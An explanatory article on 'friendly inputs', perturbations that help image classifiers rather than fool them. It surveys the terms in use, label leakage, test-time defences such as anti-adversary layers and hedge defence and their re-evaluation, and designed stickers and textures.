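# Friendly inputs: changes that help a machine learning model, and who can make use of them

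## What a friendly input is and how it differs from an adversarial example

A friendly input is an input to a machine learning model that somebody has altered, within stated limits, so that the model does better on it. The idea grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model does worse. The usual example, given for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) identifies correctly. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a wrong answer.

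Researchers have studied adversarial examples, in which a small change spoils a model's answer, since about 2013. Only later did they study whether a small change can also fix an answer. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Amicable Aid*, asked almost exactly this about image classifiers and found that it can, surprisingly well. Whether anyone can make use of this is a separate and harder question.

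### Loss, gradient and budget

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each possible answer. Its behaviour depends on a large set of internal numbers called weights. The label y is the correct answer for x, and the loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the model did on that input. Most work on friendly inputs uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

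Training consists of changing the weights in small steps so that the loss falls across many examples. The gradient tells the trainer which way to step: for each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. One can compute the same thing for the input. The weights then stay fixed, and the gradient has one entry per pixel. Attackers and helpers both work with this second gradient. (The helper is the cooperating party that alters the input, and the receiver is the model that has to answer.)

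Both parties also work under a perturbation budget, written ε. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. A typical setting is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that digital images use for each colour value.

The standard way to find a perturbation within the limit ε is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within the limit, and repeats. In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran this procedure to lower the loss instead, for 100 rounds with steps of 1/255. Their formula is the attack formula with the plus sign changed to a minus.

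### One problem with the sign reversed

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Unadversarial Examples*, set the two problems next to each other. Write δ for the change to the input and Δ for the set of changes that the rules permit:

Attacker: choose the δ in Δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y).

Helper: choose the δ in Δ that minimises L(f(x + δ), y).

Suppose, for example, that a classifier has 100 inputs and two possible answers, +1 and −1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products into a score s, and converts the score into a probability for +1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s). It answers +1 when the score is positive. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the budget is 0.1 per input. The label is +1, so the loss is log(1 + e^−s).

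The helper raises each input with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the score, so a hundred of them add 1. The attacker does the reverse and subtracts 1. Neither can do better within the budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that, for a logistic classifier, the attacker's single signed step is exactly the worst change. It moves the score by ε (the budget for each input, here 0.1) times the sum of the absolute weights. Flipping the signs of the step gives the helper's best change.

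| Score before | Loss, untouched | Loss after help | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 4.018 | 6.002 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.474 | 1.701 |
| +3 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.127 |

When the score is −0.5, the classifier is wrong, and a helpful change raises the score to +0.5 and corrects the answer. At +3, the classifier was already right. At −5, the change reduces the loss by almost a full unit, but the answer stays wrong.

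Tiny changes can have a large effect because many of them push the score in the same direction. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights and budget, the score would move by 100. Random changes mostly cancel. If someone chose the sign of each change by coin toss, the score in the 100-input example would typically move by about 0.1, a tenth of what either party achieves by choosing the signs deliberately.

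Many changes to the input have no effect on the score. For example, if two inputs both have weight +0.1, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call such changes harmless and show that for a linear layer they fill a space whose dimension is the number of inputs minus the rank of the weight matrix. For this classifier, that is 99 dimensions out of 100, and a change can help or harm only through its component along the remaining direction.

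In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, which is why PGD takes many steps. The most helpful change may therefore not be the reverse of the most harmful one. Li and colleagues measured the angle between the two changes and found it closer to a right angle on models that were less resistant to attack.

A step meant as an attack can lower the loss. This happens in fast adversarial training, where developers train a model to resist attacks by using one-step attacks that take little compute. If every attack has the same fairly large size, the model can learn to do well at exactly that distance from the clean image and poorly in between. *SORA* (2026) describes such cases, in which accuracy on the attacked images can exceed accuracy on the clean ones. So a friendly input has to be defined by its effect on the loss, rather than by the method or motive behind the change.

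The usual definition of an adversarial example also leaves out a case. It covers an input that the model gets right and a nearby one that it gets wrong, but not the reverse, where the model gets the original wrong and a nearby input right. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this as a subtle flaw in the standard wording. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) had already defined the reverse case separately, as the opposite of the attack. "Friendly input" here covers that case, and also inputs changed so that the model is more confident in an answer it already had right.

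### Why the attacker has more to gain

In the example, the helper and the attacker move the score equally far, but the attacker changes the loss more in every row of the table. This is because the loss cannot fall below zero, so its curve flattens as the score rises, and raising the score always reduces the loss by less than lowering the score by the same amount increases it. At a score of +3, the model already gives the label a probability of 95%, so the helper can reduce the loss by only about 0.03, while the attacker can increase it by 0.08. At −0.5, the helper can reduce it by 0.5. When the score is far below zero, the two change the loss by nearly equal amounts, but moving the score by one unit no longer changes the model's answer.

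The comparison changes slightly if we count right and wrong answers instead of measuring loss. With the same budget, the helper can correct any input that scores between −1 and 0, and the attacker can spoil any input that scores between 0 and 1, so their effects on accuracy depend on how many inputs fall in each range. Tao and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8/255. A well-trained wide ResNet classified 95.41% of the clean images correctly. Attack lowered that to 0%, and help raised it to 100%, a gain of 4.59 points. A much simpler network started at 58.09%, and help raised it to 99.31%, a gain of 41 points.

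Help therefore matters most where the model is wrong or unsure. This is useful to anyone who has to work with a weak model, but it worries Tao and colleagues because a helper could make a weak model look strong on a test.

### What to ask about a helper

The minimisation problem has three ingredients (y, f and Δ), and each suggests something to ask about any claimed case of help.

The helper in the formula knows the label, because y appears there. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) describes a helper that does not. It treats the model's initial prediction as the label and alters the input to make the model more confident in that prediction. In the logistic example, this helps when the score is +3, raising it to +4. When the score is −0.5, the model predicts −1, so the helper pushes the score to −1.5 and the loss to 1.701, the same result the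 attacker gets. This kind of helper therefore cannot correct mistakes. Alfarra and colleagues intended it as a defence that moves inputs away from the boundary between two answers before an attacker can push them across.

Some friendly changes depend on the image's label and hardly at all on the image itself. In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) computed one shared change per category, so every cat image gets the same faint pattern and every truck image gets another.

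How a helper can design a friendly input depends on their access to the model. Computing a gradient requires full access to the weights, which the security literature calls the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, a helper can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Someone without even that access can design the change on a different model and hope it transfers. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that models with different architectures and training sets often fail on the same adversarial examples, but this doesn't necessarily mean that helpful changes transfer too. A helper does have one advantage over an attacker, since the model's owner has a reason to share the weights.

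An attacker keeps the change small to escape notice, and Kim and colleagues treat both this inconspicuousness and the damage as defining features of an attack. A helper has no need to hide, and Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, say that helpful changes need not be subtle in most realistic settings. But helpers can change only what they control. The owner of a drone's landing pad, for example, can repaint the pad but can't change the fog or the camera. The change must also preserve the question the model has to answer. If the helper swaps a blurred photograph of a panda for a sharp photograph of a different panda, the loss will fall, but nobody will have learned anything about the first photograph.

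### The names in use

Several groups arrived at the idea within a few years of one another, and each named it afresh.

| Term | Work | What it means there |
|---|---|---|
| Unadversarial example | Salman and colleagues | An input altered to minimise the model's loss; in practice a sticker or surface texture on an object, since the helper does not control the whole image |
| Collaborative example | Li and colleagues | A close neighbour of any ordinary image, whether the model had that image right or wrong, with far lower loss; used in training to make models resist attack |
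| Inverse adversarial example | Dong and colleagues | A slightly altered image that the model classifies more accurately than the original; used as a target in adversarial training |
| Amicable aid | Kim and colleagues | The act of lowering the loss by altering an image: "weak" aid is invisible, "strong" aid destroys the picture's content |
| Assistive signal | Pestana and colleagues | A pattern on an image or object that raises confidence in the correct answer |
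| Hypocritical example | Tao and colleagues | An input that the model gets wrong, altered so that the model gets it right and its weakness stays hidden |

These terms have related but different meanings. The formal definition of an assistive image requires the model's original answer to be correct, while that of a hypocritical example requires it to be wrong, so strictly no input can be both. *Being Friends Instead of Adversaries* (2021) had already used "friendly" for a method called Friendly Training, in which a second network simplifies the training data while a classifier is still learning. The developers discard that network when training ends. By contrast, most of the inputs in the table are given to a model that has already been trained.

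### Label leakage

If a helper knows that a photograph shows a panda and can set every pixel as it likes, it can write PANDA across the picture. A receiver that can read will then give the right answer with great confidence, though the animal will be no easier to see than before. Salman and colleagues concede that someone with precise control over every pixel could encode the correct label in the image.

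The argument also holds for small changes and for changes that don't involve letters. The helper uses the label y to compute the change δ, so the altered image may carry information about the label that the original lacked. If the receiver responds to that information, its loss falls, even if the original image held no usable evidence. A drop in loss alone therefore cannot show that the input has become clearer.

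A tight limit on the size of the change does little to close this channel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each may move by up to eight steps either way, the helper has 17 options for each value, or roughly 12,500 bits in all, and naming one of ten categories takes only 3.3 bits. The helper and receiver don't have to agree on a code beforehand, because the gradient gives the helper the pattern that the receiver already treats as a sign of "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues describe the linear version of this as "accidental steganography", in which the model responds to the faint signal that lines up with its weights, even where other signals in the image are much stronger.

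The clearest evidence comes from networks that have learned nothing true about the image categories. Tao and colleagues tested a simple untrained network with random weights. It classified 8.56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is about chance, and 99.56% after a helper changed the images within the 8/255 budget. The changes can't have made the pictures clearer to a network that had never learned what a cat looks like, so the answers must have come from the helper. Two other untrained architectures reached only 57.25% and 40.64%, which suggests that how much information the helper can convey depends on how the network scales its signals. But networks trained on random labels reached 99.86% or more in all three architectures.

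Studies that made very large changes support the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues changed images until people could no longer recognise the content, and the classifiers still labelled most of them correctly. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the sign of standard attacks and produced inputs that were very different from the originals but got the same answer from the model. They present these inputs as a possible means of attack.

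It is easy to show that friendly inputs exist, because this takes a label, a gradient and a model that is sensitive to its input, and ordinary image classifiers are very sensitive. Showing that they are useful is harder, because in most situations where a model needs help, nobody has the label yet. A helper who does have the label could usually send it directly, without computing a gradient.

One exception is the owner of a landing pad, who knows what it is and cannot send messages to every passing drone, but can paint the surface. The whole purpose of the paint is to write the answer into the input, so the fair comparison is with other machine-readable signs. This is presumably why Salman and colleagues tested their stickers against QR codes. Another exception might be a helper who doesn't know the label but knows something else useful, such as which kinds of blur or noise the receiver handles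 badly. Any gain would then have to come from evidence already in the input.

Even when the helper knows the correct label, leakage may not explain all of the improvement. One check is to give the helper a false label and see whether it does equally well. In the logistic example it would, since pushing the score down is as easy as pushing it up. With adversarially trained models, which are trained to resist small changes, Tao and colleagues found that changing a wrong answer to the correct one succeeded much more often than changing a correct answer to a chosen wrong one. This suggests that the image itself contributed something. The comparison is imperfect, however, because an input that the model gets wrong may already be close to the correct category, while an input that it gets right can be far from an arbitrary wrong one.

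## Small pixel changes that correct an image classifier, with and without knowledge of the label

Much of the evidence on friendly inputs comes from image classifiers, partly because a researcher can give the helper the model's weights, the correct label and control of every pixel. With all three, the helper almost always succeeds. It is less clear where the improvement comes from, and how much of it remains when the helper has to guess the label.

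### Following the gradient to the right answer

Kim and colleagues used projected gradient descent with the sign reversed and divided the budget ε into 100 equal steps. They tried budgets of 0.05 and 10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smaller budget allows a change of about 13 of the 256 levels in a digital image, which they describe as imperceptible. The larger budget does not limit the change, because no pixel can move by more than 1. It only sets the size of each step, which is a tenth of the full range.

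The test images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and ImageNet, a much larger collection in 1,000 categories. Three widely used networks classified the images.

| Test images and network | Accuracy, untouched | Budget 0.05 | Budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 72.30% | 100.0% | 98.37% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 78.79% | 100.0% | 97.45% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.89% | 100.0% | 99.48% |
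| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.59% | 100.0% | 77.59% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.15% | 100.0% | 87.62% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 71.87% | 100.0% | 91.53% |

With the small budget, all three networks reached 100.0% accuracy on both sets, and the average probability they assigned to the correct label rounded to 1.000. One of the corrected images was an otterhound that VGG16 had misclassified as a Dandie Dinmont, a breed of terrier. Results were slightly worse with the large budget, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the coarse steps. The large-budget images are the unrecognisable pictures mentioned earlier, although Kim and colleagues support that description with examples rather than a test on human viewers.

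In their geometrical explanation, natural photographs fill only a thin region, the image manifold, within the space of all possible pixel settings. Attacks and helpful changes both push an image off the manifold, but an attack pushes it across the boundary into another category, while a helpful change keeps it within the correct one. Kim and colleagues estimated how far the aided CIFAR-100 images lay from the manifold and found that the distance grew with the budget. By their measure, more heavily aided images are less like natural photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that help makes the picture clearer.

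They also looked for a single perturbation that would help many images, by averaging the gradient over a whole set of them. This would be a promising way around label leakage, since a pattern that is the same for every image cannot encode a different label for each. Such a perturbation is harder to find than a universal attack, because an attacker only has to push each image out of its category, in any direction, while the helper has to move every image into its own category with the same shift.

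Kim and colleagues made the search easier by changing the network. They found the directions in which the training images vary most, kept the strongest 500 to 1,000, added noise along the next ten and discarded the rest. A network trained on these modified images should have category boundaries at a steeper angle to the manifold, so that an image can move further before it crosses one. These networks did respond better to a shared perturbation than ordinary ones, especially when the perturbation was allowed to be large. But Kim and colleagues fitted each perturbation to 1,000 or 2,000 labelled images and tested it on those same images, so its success can depend on chance features of that set. A test on new images would be needed to show whether the perturbation corrects a general weakness in the network.

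A single step can correct most of a classifier's mistakes. In *The Role of 'Sign' and 'Direction' of Gradient* (2020), Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa took the images that a network had misclassified and moved each one once against the gradient of the loss on the true label. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had an error rate of 36.46% on CIFAR-10. A step of 0.02 per pixel cut it to 4.29%, correcting about 88% of the mistakes. For the newer ResNet-18, the same step cut the error rate from 16.57% to 0.55%.

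A longer step corrected fewer errors. With a step of 0.30, AlexNet's error rose back to 11.42%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's error fell from 46.63% to 4.20% with a step of 0.02, but only to 45.25% with a step of 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the noise was too strong. A likely reason is that the gradient changes as the pixels change, a problem that Kim and colleagues avoid by recomputing the gradient a hundred times.

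Agarwal and colleagues changed only the misclassified images, so their error rates could not rise above the starting figure. Their helper therefore used the label twice, once to decide which images needed help and once to compute the change.

### Help for a network that has learned nothing

A test by Ye, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-inspired Reverse Adversarial Examples*, shows how little can be learned about the pictures from these accuracies. They gave LeNet, a small network originally designed for reading digits, random weights and never trained it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it scored 10.57%, about what guessing gives with ten categories. When they altered the digits with a reversed attack, without changing the weights, the score rose to 87.27%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 10.31% to 53.38%.

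As with Tao and colleagues' untrained networks, the answers must have come from the helper. The helper could just as easily have made the network classify every 7 as a 3, because none of the network's scores is connected to a particular digit before training.

The scores of 100% in the table above therefore don't show that the networks recognised the objects. This doesn't mean that a trained network ignores the object in an aided image. Separating the object's contribution from the helper's takes a different kind of test.

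### Changes that people can see

One test is to show the altered images to people. People don't share the network's weights, so a pattern that exploits only those weights shouldn't help them classify the images.

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) computes its image changes using an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The gradients of such a model tend to highlight features that people also use. The changes raise the model's score for the correct category, with a limit on their total size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

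In the first experiment, 62 people saw photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds each and chose among 16 kinds. They got 75% of the original photographs right, and up to 84% of the enhanced ones. The gains were larger on photographs that the model rated as difficult. Three general-purpose enhancement tools, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, made larger changes to the pixels but had no significant effect.

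So these changes contain something people can see. But the helper still knew the label, and visible changes can also give away the answer. In one photograph of an antelope, the procedure blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind it. This makes the photograph easier to classify as "antelope", but it is debatable whether it makes the scene clearer or just removes the evidence for "buffalo".

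Their learning experiments avoid the difficulty because the final test used only new, unmodified photographs. Beginners learned to tell apart four kinds of moth, labeled with made-up Greek names, and got feedback after every answer. One group began training on enhanced images, with the enhancement reduced in stages to zero. A control group saw ordinary images throughout. On the final test, where chance was 25%, the control group scored 47% and the enhanced-image group scored 58%. With four kinds of skin lesion, the control group scored 38% and the enhanced-image group scored 45%.

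An unaltered photograph can't contain a leaked label, so the learners must have picked up features found in real moths, such as the dot in the middle of each wing of one species, which the enhancement had enlarged. This is the best evidence in the image literature that a friendly change can highlight features that are really in the image.

The gain also depended on the order of the training images. When Talbot and colleagues shuffled the enhanced images, so that the strong enhancements no longer came first, the moth score fell to 53% and the lesion score to 39%, not significantly above the control group. They also tested unaltered photographs that the model rated as easy. Shown in shuffled order, these produced scores of 58% on moths and 45% on lesions, the same as the enhanced images in their original order. The full method, which combines selection with enhancement, scored 60% and 47%,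 but its lead over enhancement alone was not statistically significant. A teacher with a large enough collection might therefore do as well by selecting easy photographs as by enhancing images.

The altered images reflect the model's learned version of a category, which may be narrower than the real one. Strongly enhanced pictures of benign moles all became more like smooth, uniform blobs. The lesion photographs came mostly from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement could lead doctors to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin.

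### A trained helper that never sees the test label

A helper that does not have an image's label may still have had labels for other images. Ye and colleagues trained a small second network, which they call a calibrater, to alter images so that a fixed classifier does better on them. The calibrater takes in an image and produces a factor for each pixel value, and the classifier receives the image multiplied by these factors. The calibrater is trained on labelled images to lower the classifier's loss, and afterwards it works without labels.

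The classifiers were trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then tested on distorted ones, rotated by up to 20 degrees with strong shifts of brightness, contrast and colour. ResNet-18 classified 93.96% of ordinary images correctly, but only 48.35% of the distorted ones. Adding a calibrater about a tenth of its size, trained on distorted images, raised its accuracy on them to 66.46%. MobileNet's accuracy rose from 43.78% to 63.08%, and VGG16's from 48.38% to 68.04%.

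The calibrater may undo the distortion, making the colours more like those in the classifier's training images. Or it may identify the object itself and change the image so that the classifier predicts the same class. The second explanation is possible because the calibrater was trained using labels.

One of Ye and colleagues' own demonstrations shows that a calibrater can do the classifying itself. They made two rings of points, one inside the other, which a linear classifier can't tell apart because it can only draw a straight line. They then trained a calibrater, which moved the points until a straight line did separate the rings. The calibrater must have distinguished the points of one ring from those of the other, since the linear classifier couldn't.

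The experiments with compressed networks also hint that the calibrater does more than clean up images for the classifier to recognise. Ye and colleagues stored each weight of the classifiers in only two bits, which damaged them further. The compressed ResNet-18 scored 41.4% on the distorted images by itself and 70.16% with a calibrater, while the intact network scored 66.46% with its calibrater. If the calibrater only cleaned up images, one would expect the intact network to score higher, since it is the better classifier.

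Transfer to other classifiers, however, suggests, though not decisively, that the calibraters correct the distortion rather than write a guess into the image. Ye and colleagues tried each calibrater on the two networks it had not trained with, and accuracy rose in every case, by 7.8 to 15.8 percentage points. ResNet-18 reached 64.13% with MobileNet's calibrater, close to the 66.46% it got with its own. A corrected brightness level should help any classifier, whereas a code learned for one classifier should help mainly that one. But adversarial patterns often transfer, so a guess written into the image might transfer too. A simple control would be to train a network of the calibrater's size as a classifier and test it on the distorted images alone. If it scored around 65%, the calibrater's own ability to classify could explain most of the improvement.

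### Help based on the model's own guess

A helper with no labels can still use the classifier. The simplest case is the anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a defence that reinforces the model's existing prediction. It sits in front of a trained classifier and processes each image as follows.

1. The classifier labels the image, and the layer treats this answer as if it were correct.
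2. The layer computes the gradient of the loss on that answer with respect to the pixels.
3. It moves every pixel by 0.15, on the scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. It computes a new gradient at the altered image, moves every pixel by 0.15 again, and passes the result to the classifier for the final answer.

Two such moves can shift a pixel by 0.30, or about 76 levels out of 256, while the attacks in the tests were limited to 8 levels. The layer can make such large changes because it is part of the receiver and nobody looks at the altered image.

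In the published tests, the strongest classifier had been trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.53% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Adding the layer in front of the classifier raised this to 79.21%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 88.25%.

This is odd because the layer strengthens the classifier's prediction whether it is right or wrong, as the logistic example from the previous section shows. That classifier has 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, so two moves of 0.15 shift the score by 3. Suppose an image has the label +1 and a score of +0.5. The layer raises the score to +3.5, which makes the classifier very confident in the correct answer. But if an attacker with a budget of 0.1 changes the image first, the score falls to −0.5. The classifier now labels the image −1, so the layer pushes the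 score down to −3.5. The answer would have been wrong without the layer too, but the layer makes the classifier more confident in it.

Since the layer always reinforces the classifier's first answer, it doesn't move the boundary between answers. Any image that fools the classifier without the layer also fools it with the layer. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the guarantee against an attacker who knows about the layer is no better than the original classifier's. They consider this the least realistic kind of attacker and argue that a defence should also get credit for resisting attackers who can only query the model.

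The layer does change the information that reaches the attacker. At a score of +0.5, the loss changes by 0.38 for each unit of score, but at +3.5 it changes by only 0.03. An attacker who uses the protected classifier's loss therefore has a slope about thirteen times shallower to follow. If the classifier had as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image has values, the two moves would shift the score by about 92 instead of 3, and an ordinary calculation would round the loss to exactly zero. The attack would then have no slope to follow, even though the image would be no farther from the boundary.

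### Attacking every answer at once

A helper that assumes the model's first guess is right cannot correct a wrong one. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) tries to avoid this problem with hedge defence, named after hedge funds that spread their money over contradictory bets. The helper changes the image to maximise the sum of the losses for all possible labels, so it doesn't have to pick one. It starts from a random point and takes 20 steps of 4/255, within a budget of 8/255.

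The probabilities a classifier assigns must add up to 1, so raising the total loss over all categories, including the correct one, cannot lower them all together. Wu and colleagues show that raising this total is the same as moving the model away from an undecided output, in which every category gets equal probability. They argue that the correct category should win because adversarial training makes its loss change slowly as the pixels change, while the losses on the false categories, which the training does not protect, rise first.

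Without an asymmetry of this kind, the method does nothing new. In the two-answer logistic example, the total loss is lowest at a score of 0 and rises equally on both sides, so hedging pushes the score further from 0, as the anti-adversary layer does. It corrects an error only through a lucky random start. Wu and colleagues' results for a network with ordinary training fit this. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, and hedging raised it to only 1.25%, while lowering accuracy on clean images from 94.78% to 91.50%.

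They reported gains on adversarially trained networks. For the best network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.16% to 72.66%, while accuracy on clean images fell by half a percentage point. When they counted an image as correct only if all nine attacks they tried failed, the gain shrank to about 2.5 points, from 66.15% to 68.61%.

### What a re-evaluation found

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine published defences that adjust the image or the model at the moment of use, including both of these methods. Earlier tests had mostly used attacks designed for ordinary classifiers, but Croce and colleagues adapted their attack to each defence.

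Croce and colleagues tested the anti-adversary layer with RayS, an attack that uses only the label the model returns. Flattening the loss does not hinder RayS because it uses no probabilities or gradients. Accuracy under RayS was 66.6% both with and without the layer. This result also weakens Alfarra and colleagues' appeal to realistic attackers, since RayS needs less access than the query attacks in their main tests. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, and reported 86.0% accuracy with and without the layer. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's team used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too soon.

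Hedge defence starts from a random point, so it can treat the same image differently each time. Croce and colleagues averaged their attack over several random starts and aimed it at a shortened version of the defence. They also noticed a problem with the original tests, in which Wu and colleagues had mostly prepared their attacks on the undefended classifier and then passed the images to the defended one. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the clean original, so many of the supposedly attacked images that the defended classifier got right may not have been altered.

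The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for four of the nine defences. The two not yet described both use an extra network. One alters the image until a detector trained to spot attacked images no longer flags it. The other adds noise and then removes it with a generative model trained on natural images.

| Defence | Claimed | Found by Croce and colleagues | Same classifier, no defence | Running time |
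|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Altering until a detector is satisfied | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Noise removal by a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Croce and colleagues list the claim for hedge defence as 65.7%, which is lower than the AutoAttack figure quoted above. The defence did not reach even this lower figure, and it made the classifier slightly worse. Four of the nine defences weakened a classifier that was already robust. Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine significantly improves on a good classifier without a defence added, though they still think the approach is worth pursuing.

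The generative model fell furthest below its claimed result, and at 33.7% it is much worse than adversarial training. Yet it restored about a third of the correct answers for a classifier that had no resistance of its own. The anti-adversary layer and hedge defence use only the classifier, while the generative model adds outside knowledge. Its result would be expected if a helper without the label can add only knowledge that the classifier lacks.

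### Helping before the attacker arrives

The anti-adversary layer is also limited because it relies on the classifier's guesses after the attacker has already made many of them wrong. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) reverses the order. The helper is the owner of a photograph, who wants to upload it to a service that tags images automatically. Somebody may intercept the file on the way and alter it so that the service gives it a wrong or insulting tag. Because the owner has the photograph first, they can prepare it against such changes before uploading it.

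The method looks for a nearby version of the photograph that the classifier will label the same way even under attack. It runs several simulated attacks on the current version, each from a different random start, and computes how to change the photograph to reduce the loss on those attacked copies. It makes a small change in that direction, brings the photograph back within the owner's limit on pixel changes, and repeats. The owner usually doesn't have the true label, so the method uses the classifier's prediction for the clean photograph instead.

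In the logistic example, if the owner and the attacker each have a budget of 0.1, either can move the score by 1. The attacker can lower an unprepared photograph's score from +0.5 to −0.5, and the service then tags it wrongly. If the owner first raises the score to +1.5, the attacker can only lower it to +0.5, and the tag is still correct. As with the anti-adversary layer, if a photograph starts at −0.5, the owner's change moves the score further in the wrong direction.

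The strongest classifier in Alfarra and colleagues' tests correctly classified about 88% of clean images and 61% of attacked ones, so a helper who acts before the attack would start from a correct guess more often than one who acts after it. Croce and colleagues' argument against the anti-adversary layer also does not carry over to a helper who acts first. It depends on the attacker moving first and choosing which answer the helper will reinforce, whereas an attacker who moves second has to overcome an answer that the helper has already strengthened.

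Moon and colleagues report that prepared images resist a wide range of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They consider one attacker who takes the prepared photograph for the original and another who knows the method. Their rules for the second attacker favour the defence. An attack counts only if the final image lies within a set distance of the true original, which the owner has deleted and the attacker has never seen. If the attacker misjudges where the original was and produces a misclassified image slightly too far from it, the attack counts as a failure, even though the owner's photograph would still have an insulting tag.

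## Stickers and surfaces designed so that a vision model recognises an object

The helpers described so far change an image after the camera has taken it. The owner of an object, such as the landing pad mentioned earlier, can help before the picture is taken by changing how the object looks. Salman and colleagues also consider an engineer who can alter the parts that a factory robot has to recognise. Because these helpers control only the object, the new design has to help whatever the background, viewing angle or weather.

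People tend to choose colours they find easy to see, so the pad's owner might paint it bright yellow, but vision models often rely on other features. Salman and colleagues therefore use the model's gradient to design the pattern. This requires full access to a trained model and the correct label, which the object's owner usually knows.

### Training a patch

The simpler of their two methods produces a square sticker, or patch, for each category. For the category "tiger", it works as follows.

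1. The designer starts with a square of random colours.
2. The program takes a batch of labelled training photographs and keeps the ones of tigers.
3. It pastes the patch onto each photograph at a random position, angle and size.
4. It runs the classifier on the results and computes the gradient of the loss on "tiger" with respect to the pixels of the patch.
5. It moves every pixel of the patch one small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and returns to step 2.

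The placement is random during training because the designer can't know how the sticker will appear in a real picture. A pattern that helps only when it is upright, or only beside one particular tiger, will do badly on average, so training moves away from it. The perturbation budget ε doesn't apply here, so each pixel of the patch can take any colour, and the only limit is on how much of the image the patch covers.

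Salman and colleagues would have preferred to paste the patch onto the object, but most classification datasets don't record where the object is in the picture. In a training photo of a tiger, the patch could therefore land on the tiger or on the grass next to it.

### Training a surface texture

A designer who can repaint the whole object has more surface to work with. In this case, Salman and colleagues start from a mesh, which is a computer model of the object's shape, and a texture, which is a flat image that wraps around the mesh. Software called a renderer then draws the object from a given angle, and the resulting picture is given to the classifier.

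Ordinary renderers don't compute how the picture would change if the texture changed, so the gradient can't pass from the picture back to the texture. Salman and colleagues get around this by rendering everything twice.

1. The program picks a random background photograph and a random position and orientation for the object.
2. It renders the object with the current texture over that background.
3. It renders the object again in the same pose, using a special texture in which the colour of each point encodes that point's coordinates. Each pixel of this second picture reveals which point of the texture is visible there.
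4. It gives the first picture to the classifier and computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
5. It uses the coordinates from the second picture to pass each pixel's gradient on to the right point of the texture, and changes the texture by one small step.

This is an approximation because it treats every pixel in the picture as a plain copy of one point on the texture. A point in deep shadow affects the picture less than a sunlit one, but step 5 does not account for this. The classifier still receives the full rendering, with its shadows, so the loss is accurate and only the direction of the correction is approximate.

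Pestana and colleagues avoid the approximation with a differentiable renderer, which calculates how lighting and viewing angle affect each pixel. Before every step, they render a batch of images of the object from different cameras and under different lights, and they can use several classifiers at once. They see patches as a way to improve existing objects, and full textures as something a manufacturer could add from the start. For instance, a car maker could design its cars so that other companies' self-driving systems recognise them more easily.

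### Patches pasted onto photographs

Salman and colleagues first pasted their patches onto ImageNet photographs that they had not used in training. A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by 26.3%. The main text names ResNet-50 as the network, but ResNet-50 already classifies about 76% of ImageNet correctly, so a gain of 26.3 percentage points would take it past 100%. The figure may instead be for ResNet-18, the network named in the appendix's detailed ImageNet charts. ResNet-18 starts at about 70%, so the patch would have raised its accuracy to about 96%.

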